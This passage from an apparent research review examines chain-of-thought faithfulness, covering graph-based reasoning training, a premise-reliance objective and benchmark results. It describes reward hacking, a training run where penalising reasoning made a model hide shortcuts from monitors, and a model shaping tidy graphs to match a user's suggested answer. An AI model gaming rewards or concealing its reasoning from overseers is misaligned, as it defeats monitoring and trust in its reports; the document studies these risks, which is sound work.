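GSM8K+ changes the meanings of the arithmetic signs in GSM8K word problems, so that a + b might mean a + b − 2. This is meant to stop models from reciting answers they saw in training. But the program applies the new meanings when it runs a graph, so a model can write the same graph as for the original problem, whereas a model that reasons in ordinary text has to do the altered arithmetic itself.

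On the two proof tasks, a proof counts as correct only if its facts, links and intermediate conclusions all match the reference proof. Reinforcement learning with ordinary text rewarded right answers rather than matching proofs, so its low scores on these tasks are not very surprising.

iGSM, a set of computer-generated problems full of irrelevant quantities, looks like a fairer test. Even there, most of the 10-point lead over written solutions comes from one model, Gemma 2 2B, which scored 57% with graphs and 21% with written solutions. For the other three models the lead was between 1 and 3 points.

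On MATH, models did far worse writing graphs than writing ordinary text. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that models had seen many of these problems before and could use remembered solutions. That may be part of the reason, but the graph format is probably another. A competition problem often takes some exploration before it is clear what to calculate, and a model that writes only the finished calculation has to do that exploration without writing anything down. For three of the four models, most failures on MATH were wrong operations or formulas in otherwise well-formed graphs, which fits this explanation.

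The graphs were usually shorter than the text models wrote after ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference was largest for Qwen3-4B on iGSM, at 233 tokens against 1,423. On the arithmetic tasks, every model except Gemma wrote solutions even shorter than its graphs when trained to imitate written solutions. For Qwen3-4B on iGSM, these solutions averaged 112 tokens and were right 65% of the time, compared with 66% for its graphs.

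The researchers acknowledge that the method suits only tasks that a computational graph can represent. A medical recommendation or a policy argument would be hard to write as a series of additions and multiplications.

### Does the model's own answer follow the graph?

When a program computes the answer from the graph, the model gives no answer of its own to compare with it. To test faithfulness, Senatorov and colleagues trained versions that write the graph and then state an answer themselves. These versions could earn 3 more points if the stated answer was right and another 3 if it matched the result of running the graph.

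The first test compares how often the graph and the stated answer are right. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were:

| Task | Prompted with examples: graph / answer | After Graph-Based GRPO: graph / answer |
|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 5% / 57% | 68% / 68% |
| MATH | 14% / 89% | 29% / 30% |
| GSM8K+ | 11% / 21% | 44% / 0.2% |

After training, the gap between the accuracy of the model's stated answers and that of its graphs almost vanished on both iGSM and MATH. On iGSM, both accuracies rose. On MATH, the graphs improved a little, but the gap closed mainly because the accuracy of the stated answers fell by about 59 percentage points. Before training, the model often reached the right answer in a way its graphs didn't show, and after training it lost most of those right answers. An auditor might still prefer a model whose answers match its graphs, despite the lower accuracy.

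A model's stated answers and its graphs can be equally accurate and still disagree. After training, Qwen3-4B's stated answer on MATH agreed with its graph in only 69% of cases, because the two could be wrong in different ways.

In the second test, the researchers replaced a node or an operation in the graph, prompted the model again and checked whether the new answer matched the edited graph. Their strictest score counts a case only if the model's original answer matches the original graph and its new answer matches the edited one. On MATH, this score, averaged over the four models, rose from 21.4% after imitation to 40.2% after reinforcement learning. It rose from 44.0% to 48.2% on iGSM and from 49.4% to 52.4% on ProofWriter.

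They conclude that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after reinforcement learning. The separate figures for Qwen3-4B give that conclusion only weak support:

| Qwen3-4B | Prompted | Imitation | Graph-Based GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, answer matches its own graph | 6% | 87% | 90% |
| iGSM, answer matches the edited graph | 65% | 60% | 65% |
| MATH, answer matches its own graph | 15% | 54% | 69% |
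| MATH, answer matches the edited graph | 42% | 52% | 54% |

Agreement with the model's own graph, which training rewarded directly, rose the most. Agreement with edited graphs barely changed on iGSM. The prompted model also behaved oddly, nearly always ignoring its own graph but following an edited one about two-thirds of the time. The edit test may partly measure whether a model can work out the value of a graph it is given.

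All four models got 0 on the strictest score on GSM8K+, despite the reward for agreement. Qwen3-4B's stated answers were almost never right under the new arithmetic, but 42.0% were right for the original problems. Senatorov and colleagues take this to mean the model was reciting memorised answers.

A model that gives the original answer after the minus sign is redefined may have remembered it, but it may also have followed its graph and subtracted in the ordinary way. Suppose the minus sign in the pen problem now means a − b − 2, and the other signs keep their usual meanings. Running the graph then gives 24 pens and $48, while ordinary subtraction gives the original answer of $52. The share of answers that were right for the original problems (42.0%) is close to the share of correct graphs (44.3%), as we would expect if the model was following its graphs. The researchers could test this by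 editing the graph and checking whether the stated answer matches the edited graph's value under ordinary arithmetic.

### Where the answer came from, and where the graph came from

Having a program compute the answer from the graph removes one worry about written reasoning, which is that a hidden calculation in the model could override it at the last moment. But the model still chooses which graph to write.

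Suppose the user adds, "I think the answer is $72." The model could leave out the subtraction and write a graph that multiplies 3 by 12 by 2. The program would run the graph without an error and return $72. An auditor might notice that no operation uses the ten pens sold, but the graph would contain no trace of the user's remark. If the user had suggested $52, the model could have written the correct graph just to match that suggestion, and the auditor would have seen nothing wrong.

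Creswell and Shanahan's system had the same gap, but execution narrows it by removing doubt about the calculation itself. An auditor can concentrate on whether the graph fits the question. Most errors on GSM8K+ were of this kind, with wrong operations or formulas accounting for 72–87% of the total.

### Rewarding a model for relying on its premises

Liu and colleagues kept ordinary written steps and changed how the model learns from them. They started from rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which researchers have a model answer many training problems, keep the responses with right answers, and train the model to make those responses more probable.

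Standard training considers only the probability of each step given everything before it. The new objective also includes the probability of the step when the model sees only the question and the step's premises:

(1 − α) ln p(trace, everything earlier visible) + α ln p(trace, only premises visible)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second part. In the earlier example, the probability of writing "26" was 0.995 with the whole trace visible and 0.80 with only the question and "36 pens". If α is 0.1, the two parts are 0.9 ln 0.995 = −0.005 and 0.1 ln 0.80 = −0.022. The first part is already close to its maximum of 0, so most of the possible improvement would come from making "26" easier to predict from its premises.

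Liu and colleagues prove that, for small α, this is roughly the same as standard training with a penalty for relying on anything beyond the premises. Calculating that penalty directly would take a lot of computation, because it requires comparing probabilities across the model's entire vocabulary for every token.

A second change concerns off-path steps. The researchers draw the graph of each response they have kept, delete the steps that don't lead to the answer, and train on what remains. They tested the changes on Qwen3-4B. The unfaithfulness score is the share of dependence that the written premises don't explain, so lower is better:

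| Version of the model | MATH, unfaithfulness | MATH, accuracy | Omni-MATH-2, unfaithfulness | Omni-MATH-2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 75.7% | 22.1% | 34.3% |
| Standard training | 19.8% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 35.9% |
| Faithfulness objective | 19.7% | 78.5% | 21.8% | 35.9% |
| Both changes | 18.3% | 78.8% | 20.9% | 35.9% |

On MATH, every trained version ended with a higher, and therefore worse, score than the original model. Standard training improved accuracy but raised the score, and the new methods only partly reversed the increase. On Omni-MATH-2, the version with both changes scored 1.2 points below the original, but each score has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so this difference could be chance.

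The faithfulness objective alone lowered the score by only 0.1 points on MATH and 0.3 on Omni-MATH-2, compared with standard training. Liu and colleagues call this improvement relatively modest, which overstates it. Most of the reduction came from also deleting off-path steps, possibly because a trace without dead ends contains less text outside the premises for a later step to depend on. The score can then fall even if the model uses its premises no more than before.

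The objective could also lower the score without changing how the model normally reasons. Gaps in a trace can inflate the score, and the model may get used to them because this training repeatedly shows it traces with steps missing.

Training on traces with the off-path steps deleted reduced the share of dependence in off-path steps, as intended. On MATH, that share was 13.3% before training, 16.8% after standard training and 10.0% after training on the shortened traces. On Omni-MATH-2, the figures were 9.3%, 11.2% and 8.3%. Accuracy didn't fall. But these figures don't show whether the model makes fewer false starts or only writes fewer of them down.

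### Rewarding how a trace looks

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model stopped writing about reward hacking but kept doing it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

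Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

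If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

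Whether a reward for well-formed graphs would do the same probably depends on which features of the graph are rewarded. Any answer is an inference, because Google's run didn't involve reasoning graphs, and Senatorov and colleagues didn't test for unmentioned influences.

A reward for correct brackets and node names seems fairly harmless, because a model can earn it without hiding anything. A reward for valid steps is riskier. Suppose a model takes $52 from the user's remark and writes "$52, because the user suggested it". That step should fail a validity check, since a guess doesn't entail an answer. If the model instead writes out the seven tidy statements, it passes. Training would then favour the second trace, although only the first is faithful. A reward for having no unused statements would similarly favour a model that leaves out the lines of reasoning it abandoned.

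These rewards are meant to make the model reason better, and that may be the easiest way to score well on problems where it needs the written steps to reach the answer. When it can reach the answer without them, it has more room to improve the text without reasoning better. Some models may also be better at this than others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, better than any other current model.

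Running the graph to get the answer limits this risk, because the model can't write a tidy graph and then take its answer from elsewhere. But the model can still write a tidy graph that produces an answer it had already chosen.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one rewarded only for right answers and the other also rewarded for valid, well-connected graphs. They would then add a user's guess to new questions and compare how often each copy follows the guess and how often its graph includes the guess. If the second copy followed the guess just as often but included it in its graph less often, the graph reward would have had the same effect as Google's penalty.
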